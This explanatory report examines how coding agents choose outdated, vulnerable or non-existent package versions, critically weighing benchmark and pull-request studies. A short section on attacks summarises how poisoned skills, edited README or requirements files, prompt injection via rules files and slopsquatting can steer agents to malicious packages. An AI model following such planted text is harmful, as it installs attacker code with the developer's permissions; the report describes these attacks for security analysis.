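# Software supply chain risks from coding agents in ordinary use

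## How does a coding agent come to choose a project's dependencies?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can edit files, run commands and install software. The program that runs the loop and carries out the model's tool calls is called the harness; Claude Code and OpenCode are examples. People use coding agents to build whole applications from a sentence or two of instruction, and nearly every application relies on code that strangers wrote. The agent chooses some of that code itself, and even when nobody is trying to trick it, it sometimes requests an old version with a published security flaw or a package that does not exist. Such mistakes fall under software supply chain security, which deals with the risks a project takes on when it uses other people's code.

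### Packages, registries and manifests

A package is a bundle of reusable code with a name and numbered versions. Developers publish packages to a registry, a public service from which anyone can download them, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A project's dependencies are the third-party packages it declares and uses. A package's name in the registry can differ from its name in the code, which creates another opportunity for error. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the versions that language models specify, gives the example of Python code that imports `PIL` but needs the package `pillow`.

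A project lists its dependencies in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript. In PyPA's *User Guide* to pip, the standard Python installer, `SomePackage==1.0.4` is a pin, which names one exact version. `SomePackage>=1.0.4` is a range, which accepts that version or anything newer. A bare `SomePackage` means the latest version, and pip leaves out pre-releases by default.

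The packages in the manifest are direct dependencies. Most of them have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, which the installer also fetches. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an npm study which found that anyone who installs an average package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. To make an install repeatable, developers keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency. InfoQ (2026) reports that when the programmer Simon Willison locked two of his own packages, the file was 519 lines long. One line that an agent adds to a manifest can therefore bring in dozens of packages that neither the agent nor the user named.

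### Why installing a package can run its code

Installing a package, unlike downloading a document, may well execute code. According to PyPA's *Secure installs*, a pip install by default involves "running arbitrary code from distributions", though much depends on the format. Pip can unpack a wheel, which is a ready-built archive, without running the code inside. A source distribution must be built first, and an older kind has a build file, `setup.py`, that is a program. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* says that this program runs when pip builds, installs or even just downloads the package. Pip uses a wheel if it finds one and otherwise falls back on source, so a single transitive dependency without a wheel is enough to let a package's code run during installation.

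Before version 12 of npm, `npm install` automatically compiled native code and ran any script that a JavaScript dependency had marked to run before, during or after installation (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). Version 12 ended this in July 2026, and such scripts now run only if the project explicitly allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). The security company Socket points out that npm skips an unapproved script with a warning and the install still succeeds.

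The new default removes one opportunity for a package's code to run, but the code still runs as soon as a program imports the package. Agents tend to import packages within minutes because they test what they build. In their experiments, Bagmar and Saraf prompted agents to install all dependencies and then import the main module to check that the setup works. Any code that runs during the import has the developer's permissions.

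Bagmar and Saraf argue that this situation was survivable because developers glance at a command before pressing Enter, and that agents remove that check. How far they remove it depends on the settings. Claude Code shows a preview of the command and asks for approval. The other three harnesses they tested, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent, ran commands at once when started with automatic execution switched on. A prompt for approval does not guarantee that the developer pays attention, either. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan warn of approval fatigue, in which developers come to accept an assistant's output without checking it.

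### From "build a Django website" to an installed package

Chen, of the security research group Tencent Xuanwu Lab, takes "Build a Django website" as a typical instruction and divides the agent's response into understanding the request, deciding which packages and versions to use, and carrying out the decision by writing a manifest and running an install command. The user has named only Django, a widely used Python framework for websites. According to Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, any engineer in this position must still decide whether to use an outside package at all, which one, which version, whether something already in the project would do, and how to write the choice into the manifest.

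Even when Django is settled, an agent still chooses whether to use other packages. A site may also need image handling or a database driver, and the agent can write some functions from scratch. In *YUL*, a paper on a tool that checks the dependencies agents declare, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) set 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency. In 34 of 180 runs without the tool, Claude Opus 5.5 never declared the package the researchers had built the task around.

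It is hard to determine how often agents add new dependencies to existing projects. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) written by agents. Only 1.3% of them added a new dependency, for a total of 2,128 additions. Singla and colleagues used the same collection of pull requests and counted roughly 24,000 additions by agents. They covered seven ecosystems and Twist and Zhang covered four languages, but that can hardly account for a tenfold gap. The two teams' different rules for reading manifests probably explain much of the rest. Twist and Zhang also found that much of the variety in what agents added came from a few pull requests that created new projects. This is relevant to the Django request because an agent has the most to decide when it starts from an empty folder.

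To choose a package, the model first produces a name from its training data. The name is usually right for common needs. Chen found that one popular model was more likely to make mistakes on unusual requests, such as one for components to improve a site's visual effects, and sometimes made up names for them.

The version an agent installs depends heavily on how it records its choice. If it runs `pip install django`, the command contains no version, so pip looks in the registry and fetches the latest stable release. In December 2026 that is the 6.1 series, which Django dates to August 2026. If the agent instead writes `requirements.txt` by hand and adds a version without looking one up, the number can only come from its training data, where older releases have had years to accumulate mentions. Chen shows a file of this kind that lists Django 4.2.7, a 2023 release with an SQL injection flaw,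 a bug that lets an outsider insert commands into the site's database queries. When the agent installs from the file, pip fetches 4.2.7 without an error because that version exists.

In the runs that Sharma and colleagues recorded, the agents mostly added Go, Rust, JavaScript and Python packages with commands such as `go get`, `cargo add` or `uv add`, which look up the latest release and write it into the manifest. They seldom ended up with an old release. GitHub Actions, an automation service, has no equivalent command, so the name and version of each reusable step must be written into a workflow file directly. There, both agents wrote lines such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1.

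Running an install command does not guarantee the newest version, however. The agent may specify a version from memory, as in `npm install react@19.3.1`. Pip does not upgrade a package that is already installed unless the agent requests an upgrade. Some installers also hold back very new releases; pnpm, an alternative to npm, has by default required releases to be at least 24 hours old since version 11. An agent that writes the dependency entry by hand can still get a current version if it queries the registry first, or if it writes a bare name or an open-ended range and leaves the selection to the installer. With either method, what matters is whether the agent or the installer checks the registry and uses the result to choose the version.

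The finished manifest rarely shows how the agent chose the dependencies. Twist and Zhang found that agents stated a version for 75% of the dependencies they added, and consider this good practice. Stating a version helps make installs repeatable. But the version may be years old, and several package managers write one automatically, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the agents chose.

### Ordinary use and the attacks outside it

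Use is ordinary when the user isn't trying to mislead the agent and nothing the agent reads was written to mislead it. The Django request in an empty folder is an example. Chen tested models in what he similarly calls "clean" development environments, without malicious prompts or injected code, and still found outdated versions and invented names.

Agents often install the right packages in ordinary use. As a control for their attack experiments, Bagmar and Saraf also ran agents on harmless projects, and every agent installed the correct packages. They call this test narrow. Unlike in the Django case, the projects already listed their dependencies, so the agents did not have to write the list themselves.

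An agent's error, the exposure it leaves, and exploitation by someone else are separate events that are easily confused. In the Django example, the error occurs when the agent writes 4.2.7, and the exposure begins once the site runs on that version. Exploitation requires someone else to find the site and use the flaw, which may never happen, and the site may not even call the faulty function. If the agent instead invents a package name, the install fails and no foreign code runs, but somebody could register the unclaimed name and wait for the next agent to repeat the mistake, a practice known as slopsquatting. A study that counts bad versions in manifests measures errors, a much earlier stage than a count of break-ins would measure.

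In the better-known attacks on coding agents, the attacker acts first. Bagmar and Saraf describe a hypothetical attacker who edits a README, a requirements file or a build file so that the agent downloads from an untrusted server, installs a vulnerable version, or picks up `azurecore` where the project needs `azure-core`. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) alter a skill, a reusable instruction file that an agent loads as trusted guidance, so that it steers the agent towards an attacker's package during harmless tasks. They contrast this with ordinary package hallucination, which earlier research had treated as a "passive model failure". Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, and Gumbley and Ryan describe how rules files and connections to outside tools can carry those instructions.

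All of these need planted text, but Sharma and colleagues observe that an agent can choose a stale version without any attacker involved. A pin on Django 4.2.7 looks the same whether a malicious contributor put it in the setup instructions or the model supplied it from memory. Someone can find and delete planted text, but if the pin came from the model's memory, there is nothing to delete, and the same request may well produce the same pin again.

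Chen describes a user who asks for the package `aihottp`, a misspelling of `aiohttp`, and an agent that tries to install a poisoned package under the misspelled name. This counts as ordinary use because the user is honest and the agent has read nothing malicious, but it is a borderline case because the user made the mistake and an attacker had prepared the package in advance.

### Four kinds of error

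An agent's own mistakes in choosing dependencies fall into four kinds, which differ in what happens at installation.

| Error | Definition | Example | Result of installing | Source of example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale version | A declared version or range that does not admit the latest stable release | `pandas<3`, when the latest release is 3.0.6 | An older release installs | Sharma and colleagues |
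| Known-vulnerable version | A version for which a security advisory was already public at the time of the choice | `cryptography==41.0.3`, which has seven catalogued flaws | The flawed release installs | Wang and colleagues |
| Non-existent version | A version number that never existed for a real package | `opencv-python==4.8.0`; the real releases have four-part numbers, such as 4.8.0.76 | The install fails | Wang and colleagues |
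| Hallucinated package name | A name that the model produces although the registry has no such package at that time | `numpyfast` | The install fails, unless someone has since registered the name | Sharma and colleagues |

Stale versions often have published flaws, as Django 4.2.7 does, but a stale version may have none, and the latest release may have one that its maintainers have not yet fixed. An old version number in a manifest is not always stale either, since `requests>=2.31.0` allows every later release, whereas `requests==2.31.0` allows only that version.

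Choosing a real package that is the wrong one is also a different mistake from hallucinating a name. The deprecated package `sklearn` was downloaded about 1.8 million times in one month in mid-2026, which Bagmar and Saraf attribute to developers who wanted `scikit-learn`. People make this mistake too, and checking that the package exists will not catch it.

When an install fails, an agent working in a loop passes the error message back to the model, which can try another package name or version number. The `cryptography` pin produces no such message. Wang and colleagues chose it as their opening example because the version exists and installs cleanly, so nothing prompts the developer or the build system to check it again.

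## Why do language models write down old and vulnerable versions?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After `cryptography==`, it writes characters that are likely to follow, based on its training text. This step doesn't check which releases exist or which have published flaws. Unless a tool has just fetched the current version number from the registry, the model tends to write one that appeared often in its training text.

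Familiar version numbers tend to be old because developers have had years to copy them into manifests, tutorials and forum answers. A release from just before a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, has had little time to accumulate mentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each release gains 100 mentions a month in its first year and 20 a month after that. At the cutoff, a two-year-old release has 1,440 mentions and a two-month-old one has 200. A model that reproduced those proportions would write the older number about seven times as often, and one that always chose the more likely continuation would write it every time.

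Old releases are riskier because researchers have had longer to find flaws in them, and maintainers usually fix those flaws in later releases.

### Old versions in the training text

Real manifests contain many old pins. For *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) parsed roughly 70,000 `requirements.txt` files from public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars. The exact pins on NumPy, SciPy and the machine-learning library PyTorch covered nearly the whole release history of each, and many of them specified versions that were several years old. The developers often had good reason to keep old versions, since an upgrade can break working code.

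The training text can also be older than the cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested open models on monthly snapshots of 5,000 Wikipedia articles to find the month whose wording each model predicted best. One model, RedPajama, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it best predicted the wording from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its data were versions from before 2023. New web crawls pick up a lot of old text, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss near-copies.

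Their results for a model called Pythia come close to an experiment on the effect of repetition. Pythia's standard training data contained three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and the model's fit peaked sharply at that month. When its developers removed the duplicates and trained it again, the best fit moved to an earlier date. This shows that repetition can shift the date a model reproduces, though the evidence covers encyclopedia articles in models from 2024 or before and applies to version numbers only by analogy.

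Models also do not reliably distinguish between versions of a library. Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on functions from 29 releases of the three libraries. On functions that had changed over time, the models were less accurate for newer releases. Describing the required function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but adding the version number to the prompt gave no measurable gain. They point out that outdated knowledge often goes unnoticed because the old function calls still run. An agent that could look up the documentation therefore has no particular reason to do so.

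### How PinTrace counts

Wang and colleagues, whose `cryptography` example appeared above, built a benchmark called PinTrace to measure which versions models choose. It consists of 1,000 questions that programmers posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025, and covers 267 Python libraries. The team balanced the sample so that pandas and NumPy would not dominate it. They asked each of ten models every question once: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven models with downloadable weights.

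Each model answered in two formats. In the manifest format, it wrote code and a `requirements.txt` file. In the inline format, it added a comment with a version number to each import line, as in `import numpy # version==1.24.3`. The models had no tools, so they answered from memory.

Wang and colleagues then looked up each version on PyPI and in OSV, a public vulnerability database, using data from February 2026. They counted a version as vulnerable if it had at least one CVE, an entry in the standard catalogue of published flaws. Where a model gave no version, they filled in the latest release as of that month, and they included these versions when counting vulnerabilities.

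Their measures need six counts:

- N is the number of times a model's answers use a third-party library.
- P is the number of those uses for which the model wrote a version.
- V is the number of written versions that exist on PyPI.
- R is the number of uses with a real version, including the filled-in ones.
- F is the number of uses in R whose version has a CVE.
- T is the number of tasks with at least one such use.

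| Measure | Formula | GPT-5.4, manifest | GPT-5.4, inline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification rate | P / N | 6.45% | 95.18% |
| Validity rate | V / P | 98.86% | 91.29% |
| Library vulnerability rate | F / R | 21.96% | 40.51% |
| Task exposure rate | T / 1,000 | 28.1% | 46.2% |

This report uses the validity formula that fits the published figures. Wang and colleagues divide R by N in their metrics section, but GPT-5.4's 98.86% in the manifest format corresponds to 174 of the 176 versions it wrote.

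The `cryptography==41.0.3` pin comes from a different set of tasks, but it can illustrate the counting. It would add one to P because the model wrote a version, and one each to V and R because PyPI has that release. It would add only one to F, even though the release has seven CVEs. The task would then count as exposed even if every other library in the answer was clean and the code never called a faulty function, because exposure means only that a flawed release is present.

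With the inline prompt, where they were asked for a version on every line, seven of the ten models supplied one for more than 70% of uses. In manifests, the three commercial models supplied one for less than 16% and mostly wrote bare package names.

### How far behind the versions are

In the inline answers, each model's median version was between 9 and 31 months older than its training cutoff. The lag varies mostly because the models have different cutoffs. Kimi-K2.5 has the shortest lag and Qwen3.5-397B the longest, but their median versions date from July 2023 and June 2023. Wang and colleagues list the two models' cutoffs as April 2024 and January 2026, so Qwen3.5's more recent training data did not lead it to write more recent versions. GPT-5.4's median version was newer, from roughly spring 2024, about 16 months before its August 2025 cutoff.

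The exact lags are somewhat uncertain, because the team got the cutoffs for six of the ten models, including the two at the ends of the range, by asking the models. Six models also wrote `numpy==2.2.5`, which was released in April 2025, after all of their listed cutoffs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models extrapolated from the numbering pattern. This is plausible for Llama 4 Scout, which came out that same month. For the four of these models whose cutoffs came from their own answers, a wrong cutoff seems at least as likely, and would mean that their true lags are longer than reported.

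Old versions can also fail to install on newer releases of Python. On a separate set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's inline answers installed and passed an automatic check under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12, which had dropped `distutils`, a component many old packages need to build. When the models didn't specify a version, compatibility instead improved from Python 3.8 to 3.12.

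Different models also converge on the same versions. Across all ten models, 1.24.3 made up 43% of the inline annotations for NumPy, and 4.2.0 made up 43% of those for Django. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75% named 2.31.0, although PyPI has more than 50 versions of it. If one of these versions has a flaw, it spreads to otherwise unrelated projects.

The training-frequency explanation fits all this well. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and if they always choose the most likely continuation, a version that is popular in that text becomes nearly universal in their output. But the evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues did not count version strings in the models' training data, which most AI developers do not release. Recent training text also includes code that earlier models wrote, which could reinforce the same version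 numbers. That would still be a frequency effect, but it would no longer come only from code written by human developers.

### How many of the choices are vulnerable

With inline comments, between 36.7% (Qwen3-30B) and 55.7% (Kimi-K2.5) of tasks ended up with at least one version that has a known flaw. With a manifest, the range was 21.8% (Llama 4 Scout) to 44.3% (Qwen3-30B). These ranges are not estimates for ordinary projects, because Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded CVE, so that a model could pick a vulnerable version in every task. The rates would be lower on a random selection of packages, since some would have no known flaw in any version.

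The manifest figures have a more serious problem, because the researchers filled in most of the versions flagged for GPT-5.4. The model wrote only 174 valid versions in that format, yet the study flagged 427 of its library uses. Even if all 174 were vulnerable, at least 253 of the flags, or 59%, fell on filled-in versions. At a vulnerability rate of 21.96%, 427 flags imply about 1,944 uses with a real version, of which the researchers filled in about 1,770. So between 14% and 24% of the filled-in uses were flagged, even though each had the latest release available at the time.

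The study records `django==6.0.1` 400 times across all ten models, more than any other flagged version in the inline answers. Most of these records probably came from the rule for filling in missing versions. The study presents them as a case of models converging on a vulnerable release, but Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026, and the study also reports that GPT-5.4 never named a version released after its August 2025 cutoff. The next Django release, 6.0.2, came out on February 3, 2026, and fixed three high-severity flaws (Django, 2026). If the team collected its list of releases just before that day and its list of vulnerabilities just after, the newest Django release on its list would have counted as vulnerable. Django appears in 88 of the 1,000 tasks, so 6.0.1 alone could account for up to about 9 of GPT-5.4's 28.1 percentage points of exposure in the manifest format.

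Wang and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the latest release raises their validity and compatibility figures for manifests. They concentrate their security analysis on the inline answers, where models wrote more versions, but they do not separate the flags on versions the models wrote from the flags on filled-in versions. They tell developers that unspecified dependencies "cannot carry known CVEs", which contradicts their own method. They also do not explain how they reduced ranges such as `requests>=2.31.0` to a single version.

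The inline figures are a better measure of version choice for models that nearly always wrote a version. GPT-5.4 omitted the version in only about 115 of its 2,387 inline uses, so at least 712 of its 827 flags were for versions it wrote. Qwen3-30B wrote a version in barely a quarter of its uses, so its 36.7%, the lowest inline figure, is weak evidence of which versions it tends to choose.

The commercial models seldom wrote versions in manifests, so comparing the two formats gives a rough estimate of how much versions written from memory add to task exposure. Exposure rose from 28.1% to 46.2% for GPT-5.4, from 30.6% to 50.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 33.8% to 50.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On these libraries, versions from memory therefore add about 17 to 20 percentage points to a baseline of around 30%. The comparison is crude because the models did not use exactly the same libraries in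 both formats, but it measures their contribution more fairly than the headline range does. Some of the baseline was unavoidable, since 8.67% of the libraries had no release free of known flaws.

The severity figures are also weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' inference that models prefer versions with especially severe flaws. In the inline answers, 63% to 75% of the flagged versions were rated High or Critical, compared with 29% of all Python entries in the OSV database. But each OSV entry describes a single flaw, while a version can have several and gets one rating, presumably that of its worst flaw. The gap could therefore arise without any preference for severe flaws. If each flaw independently had a 29% chance of being rated High or Critical, a version with three flaws would have a 64% chance of containing at least one with such a rating.

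Most of the flaws were public before training ended, from 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91% for Qwen3.5-397B, counting each CVE once per model. Late disclosure therefore explains only a minority of the cases. A plausible reason for the rest is that advisories describe the affected versions in a few places, while the pinned versions appear in many manifests that do not mention the flaws. To avoid a vulnerable version, a model would have to connect it to the advisory as it writes, and telling models to avoid such versions hardly changed the results.

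Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a small upgrade would rarely have been enough. For 95% of the 1,289 distinct flagged versions, they found no clean release with the same major version, which is the first part of the version number and usually changes when an update may break existing code. They also found that 91% of the libraries had a clean release in some major version, and the two findings are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the flagged versions belonged to superseded major versions. For some packages, changing the major version is a smaller step than it sounds. The maintainers of `cryptography` raise the major version with almost every substantial release, so moving from 41 to a later one is fairly routine.

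### Versions that never existed

A model can also predict a version that nobody ever published. In PinTrace's inline answers, 2,998 library uses, or about 11%, had a version that matched no release on PyPI. In 92% of these cases, the version number followed the library's usual style but the release did not exist. In the other 241, the package name did not match, as with `scikit_learn` for `scikit-learn`. Some of these mismatches came from gaps in the researchers' table for translating import names into package names.

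MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each wrote the truncated `opencv-python==4.8.0`, mentioned earlier, 16 times, and Qwen3.5-397B wrote it 14 times. A likely source of the mistake is OpenCV itself, the image-processing library inside the package, which did have a 4.8.0 release.

Real versions can also fail to install, because they are too old for the current Python or because two pinned packages require incompatible versions of a third. To test whether the version or the code caused such failures, Wang and colleagues took failed answers in which none of the specified versions had a known flaw and tried versions up to three releases earlier or later without changing the code. This fixed the installation error in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, so the chosen version must have caused those failures.

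A higher and more widely quoted figure for non-existent versions comes from Sonatype, a company that sells tools for choosing and checking dependencies. In its *From Guesswork to Grounded*, 27.76% of 36,870 upgrade recommendations named a version that does not exist. All the recommendations came from one model, which Sonatype's *Methodology* identifies as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, although Wang and colleagues cite the figure as a finding about language models in general. Sonatype took the direct dependencies of business applications it had scanned between June and August 2025, from the main registries for Java, JavaScript, Python and .NET. GPT-5 recommended a version for each dependency, with its confidence and a short reason, but had no access to live registry data.

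Sonatype's rate is about two and a half times PinTrace's, probably partly because they asked models different questions. PinTrace let a model fall back on the most familiar version, while Sonatype asked for upgrades. An upgrade usually requires a higher version number, which pushes the model towards recent releases, the ones least covered in its training text. The packages, registries and models also differed.

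GPT-5's stated confidence predicted its errors well. It invented 1.7% of the versions it gave with high confidence, 19.2% of those with medium confidence and 47.4% of those with low confidence. By Sonatype's count, only 23 of the 10,235 invented versions were given with high confidence, although the company warns of dangerous mistakes made "with high confidence". A tool that looked up every answer below high confidence would have caught nearly all the invented versions, but it would have had to check 96% of the answers.

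Sonatype later repeated the test on roughly the same 37,000 components with seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. Williams (2026) reported the results that March in *Sonatype finds live data beats larger AI models on upgrades*. According to Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, about one in four versions recommended by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not exist, compared with about one in 16 for the best of the newer models. Over the same period, the share of answers that recommended no change rose from about 17% to about 33%.

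Sonatype concludes that the newer models had become more cautious and had not learned which versions exist, but its figures do not establish this. Invented versions fell by about 19 percentage points, and recommendations of no change rose by about 16. Caution could explain most of the improvement only if nearly every additional "no change" replaced an invented version, which Sonatype does not show. Recommending no change can also be correct, and 93% to 95% of these recommendations were for components without known vulnerabilities.

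Sonatype's commercial interest matters most where it compares the models with its own product, because it judges both by its own severity ratings and security scores. Whether a version exists is a simpler question, though Sonatype relied on its own registry data for that too.

The rerun also shows that models still tend to choose old releases when asked for an upgrade. Three models advised moving from version 0.4.0 of vLLM, a program for running language models, to 0.6.3. That version exists, but upgrading to it would have raised the number of high and critical flaws from 5 to 16. Sonatype recommended 0.17.0 at the time.

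## How often do working agents choose outdated or vulnerable versions?

The models in those tests had to answer from memory. A working agent can query the registry or let an installer pick the version, so its error rate could be much lower. In autumn 2026, Sharma and colleagues gave agents fresh tasks and checked whether they declared the latest release. Singla and colleagues searched pull requests from 2025 for versions with published flaws. Their headline rates, 29% and 2.46% respectively, differ so much mainly because the first is for outdated versions and the second is for vulnerable ones.

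### Sixty tasks that never mention a dependency

Sharma and colleagues took the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems: PyPI, npm, GitHub Actions, Maven (for Java), Go modules and Cargo (for Rust). For each package, a coding agent wrote a one-line request for a feature that the package provides, and the researchers reviewed the requests by hand. One request is for a new Python project that does "heavy numerical array and matrix computations", for which most programmers would use NumPy.

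Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times. A run was valid if the agent declared the package behind the task. Opus had 146 valid runs out of 180, and DeepSeek had 139. The researchers judged staleness against the latest releases as of October 2, 2026.

Opus declared a stale version in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek in 39%, but the rates varied enormously between ecosystems.

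| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Maven | 6 of 30 (20%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 (12%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Go | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All six | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

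GitHub Actions accounts for 30 of Opus's 42 stale runs and 30 of DeepSeek's 54. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on the decision to give every ecosystem ten tasks, regardless of how often people use it. Without GitHub Actions, Opus's rate falls to 10% and DeepSeek's to 22%. Nearly all of the remaining gap between the agents comes from Maven. Across the other four ecosystems, 6 of Opus's 86 runs (7%) and 5 of DeepSeek's 79 (6%) were stale.

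In existing projects, agents seldom work on the kind of file where they did worst. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites Ghaleb's finding that agents rarely edit the configuration of continuous integration, the automated building and testing of each change. When they do, they mostly edit GitHub Actions files. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found that only about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests changed application code and deployment files together. The 100% rate therefore applies to an uncommon task, though an agent that sets up a new project may well write such a file.

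The number of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Opus had 14 stale runs in each of the three repetitions, and its count within each ecosystem didn't change either. The same tasks probably went wrong each time, and if so, its 12 stale runs outside GitHub Actions come from about four tasks. The results are reproducible, though. When Sharma and colleagues reran all the tasks to test their tool for blocking stale versions, the agents' choices before the tool corrected them were stale in 42 of 144 runs for Opus and 54 of 148 for DeepSeek.

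The absence of stale versions on npm is weak evidence because Opus declared the intended package in only three of the ten npm tasks per repetition, or nine runs in total. This is probably because many of the most-downloaded npm packages are small helpers that an agent can replace with a few lines of its own code. Even if the nine runs were independent, an agent that chose stale versions 28% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of choosing none. The PyPI result is stronger evidence, with no stale versions in 44 runs between the two agents.

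The experiment also misses some stale versions. It scores only the package each task is meant to test, although an agent often declares several. In one DeepSeek run on a Docker task with the blocking tool on, the tool rejected three other outdated actions along with the intended one, and the run still counted once. The share of runs with any stale dependency is therefore probably higher than the published rates. The experiment also counts an open-ended range as current, but an installer can still pick an older release from it, for example if a lockfile requires one.

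### Why the agents declared old versions

In the transcripts, both agents wrote GitHub Actions tags such as `v4` from memory, although they could have checked the action's list of releases. Maintainers normally move the `v4` tag to the newest version 4 release, so the workflow receives these releases automatically, unlike a project with an exact pin. However, it stays on version 4 until somebody edits the file.

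The stale Cargo runs also came from memory, because the agents typed a version into the manifest instead of running `cargo add`.

On Maven, the agents differed in how often they looked up versions. Opus queried Maven Central, the main Java registry, in 24 of 30 runs before it wrote the manifest. DeepSeek queried it in 14, mostly for the web framework Spring Boot, and wrote the versions of other libraries from memory. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit, when the latest release was 6.1.3.

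Looking up a version did not always help. DeepSeek chose outdated versions in 19 Maven runs but skipped the lookup in only 16, so it must have looked up a version in at least three of those 19. Twice it used a search service whose outdated index listed Spring Boot 3.5.3 as the newest release. In another run it found the latest release of a MySQL database driver, 26.7.0, which was the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

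The agents chose some old versions deliberately and for good reason. Both pinned an old release of `golang.org/x/tools`, a set of Go libraries, because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. For a Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, they mostly chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21. DeepSeek chose its version by building the project with successively older Kotlin releases until one worked.

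Sharma and colleagues do not count deliberate choices separately, but these may account for a large share of the stale runs outside GitHub Actions. If the Go pin explains all three of Opus's stale Go runs, and the Kotlin pin explains two or three of its six stale Maven runs, Opus had a compatibility reason in five or six of its 12 stale runs. Its rate of stale runs without such a reason in those five ecosystems would then be closer to 5% than 10%.

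### Known-vulnerable versions in real pull requests

An outdated version may have no known flaw, so Sharma and colleagues' rates do not show how often agents chose a vulnerable one. Singla and colleagues measured this in AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests. Their subset covers 2,807 popular repositories, with 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by humans. In manifest changes across seven ecosystems, they found 117,062 dependency additions, removals and version updates. For each version that a pull request introduced, they checked for advisories that were public before the pull request.

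| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Those with a known-vulnerable version | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of the vulnerable choices with a patched release available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of the vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerable dependency | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect on vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

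Agents chose a known-vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as humans. Most of these choices were avoidable, since a patched release already existed in 87% of the agents' cases and 83% of the humans'. The agents' choices were also harder to fix, as more than a third required upgrading to a new major version, compared with about an eighth of the humans' choices. This is consistent with agents choosing older releases, though Singla and colleagues did not measure how old the versions were.

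Agents and humans introduced critical flaws at almost the same rate, just under eight per 1,000 added or updated dependencies (290 flaws from agents and 305 from humans). Agents introduced flaws rated High, the next level down, more than twice as often as humans, at about 17 per 1,000 compared with 7. Critical flaws made up a smaller share of the agents' flaws (12.0%, compared with 23.3% for humans) only because agents also introduced so many less severe ones. Agents introduced far more flaws in total, 2,418 against 1,309, because one vulnerable version can have several.

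Agents added a net 98 vulnerable dependencies while humans removed a net 1,316, but most of that 1,414 gap comes from fixes. Humans fixed 1,149 more vulnerable dependencies than agents did, which accounts for 81% of the gap, and new vulnerable choices account for the other 265. A fix could be an upgrade or a removal, and humans removed dependencies about 23,700 times, compared with about 15,700 for agents. The number of fixes depends on the assigned work as well as on judgement, because a developer who asks an agent to add a button has not asked it to fix vulnerable dependencies.

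### How far the comparison with humans can be trusted

Singla and colleagues present the human pull requests only as context because they do not know whether humans and agents had the same tasks. Their counts suggest that the work was quite different. Human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes, compared with fewer than two for agents. A few human pull requests that upgraded many packages at once could produce this gap, and would also add many fixes.

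Another sample suggests that the broad mix of tasks was similar. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) classifies 20.7% of agents' pull requests and 21.2% of humans' as build, integration and maintenance work. But these categories are too broad to settle the matter, since they include both new compiler settings and security upgrades. A fair test would give agents and people the same tasks in the same repositories, and none of these studies does that.

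How the researchers counted changes could also affect the 2.46%. Singla and colleagues found about ten times as many additions by agents as Twist and Zhang did in the same collection. If the larger count includes lines that an agent only moved or copied, then some of the 924 vulnerable choices were made by whoever first wrote the line. The changes are also not independent. An agent that copies one old version into 20 manifests in a repository could add 20 to the count. Singla and colleagues report no margin of error that allows for this, so the size of the gap between agents and humans is less certain than it appears from the large totals.

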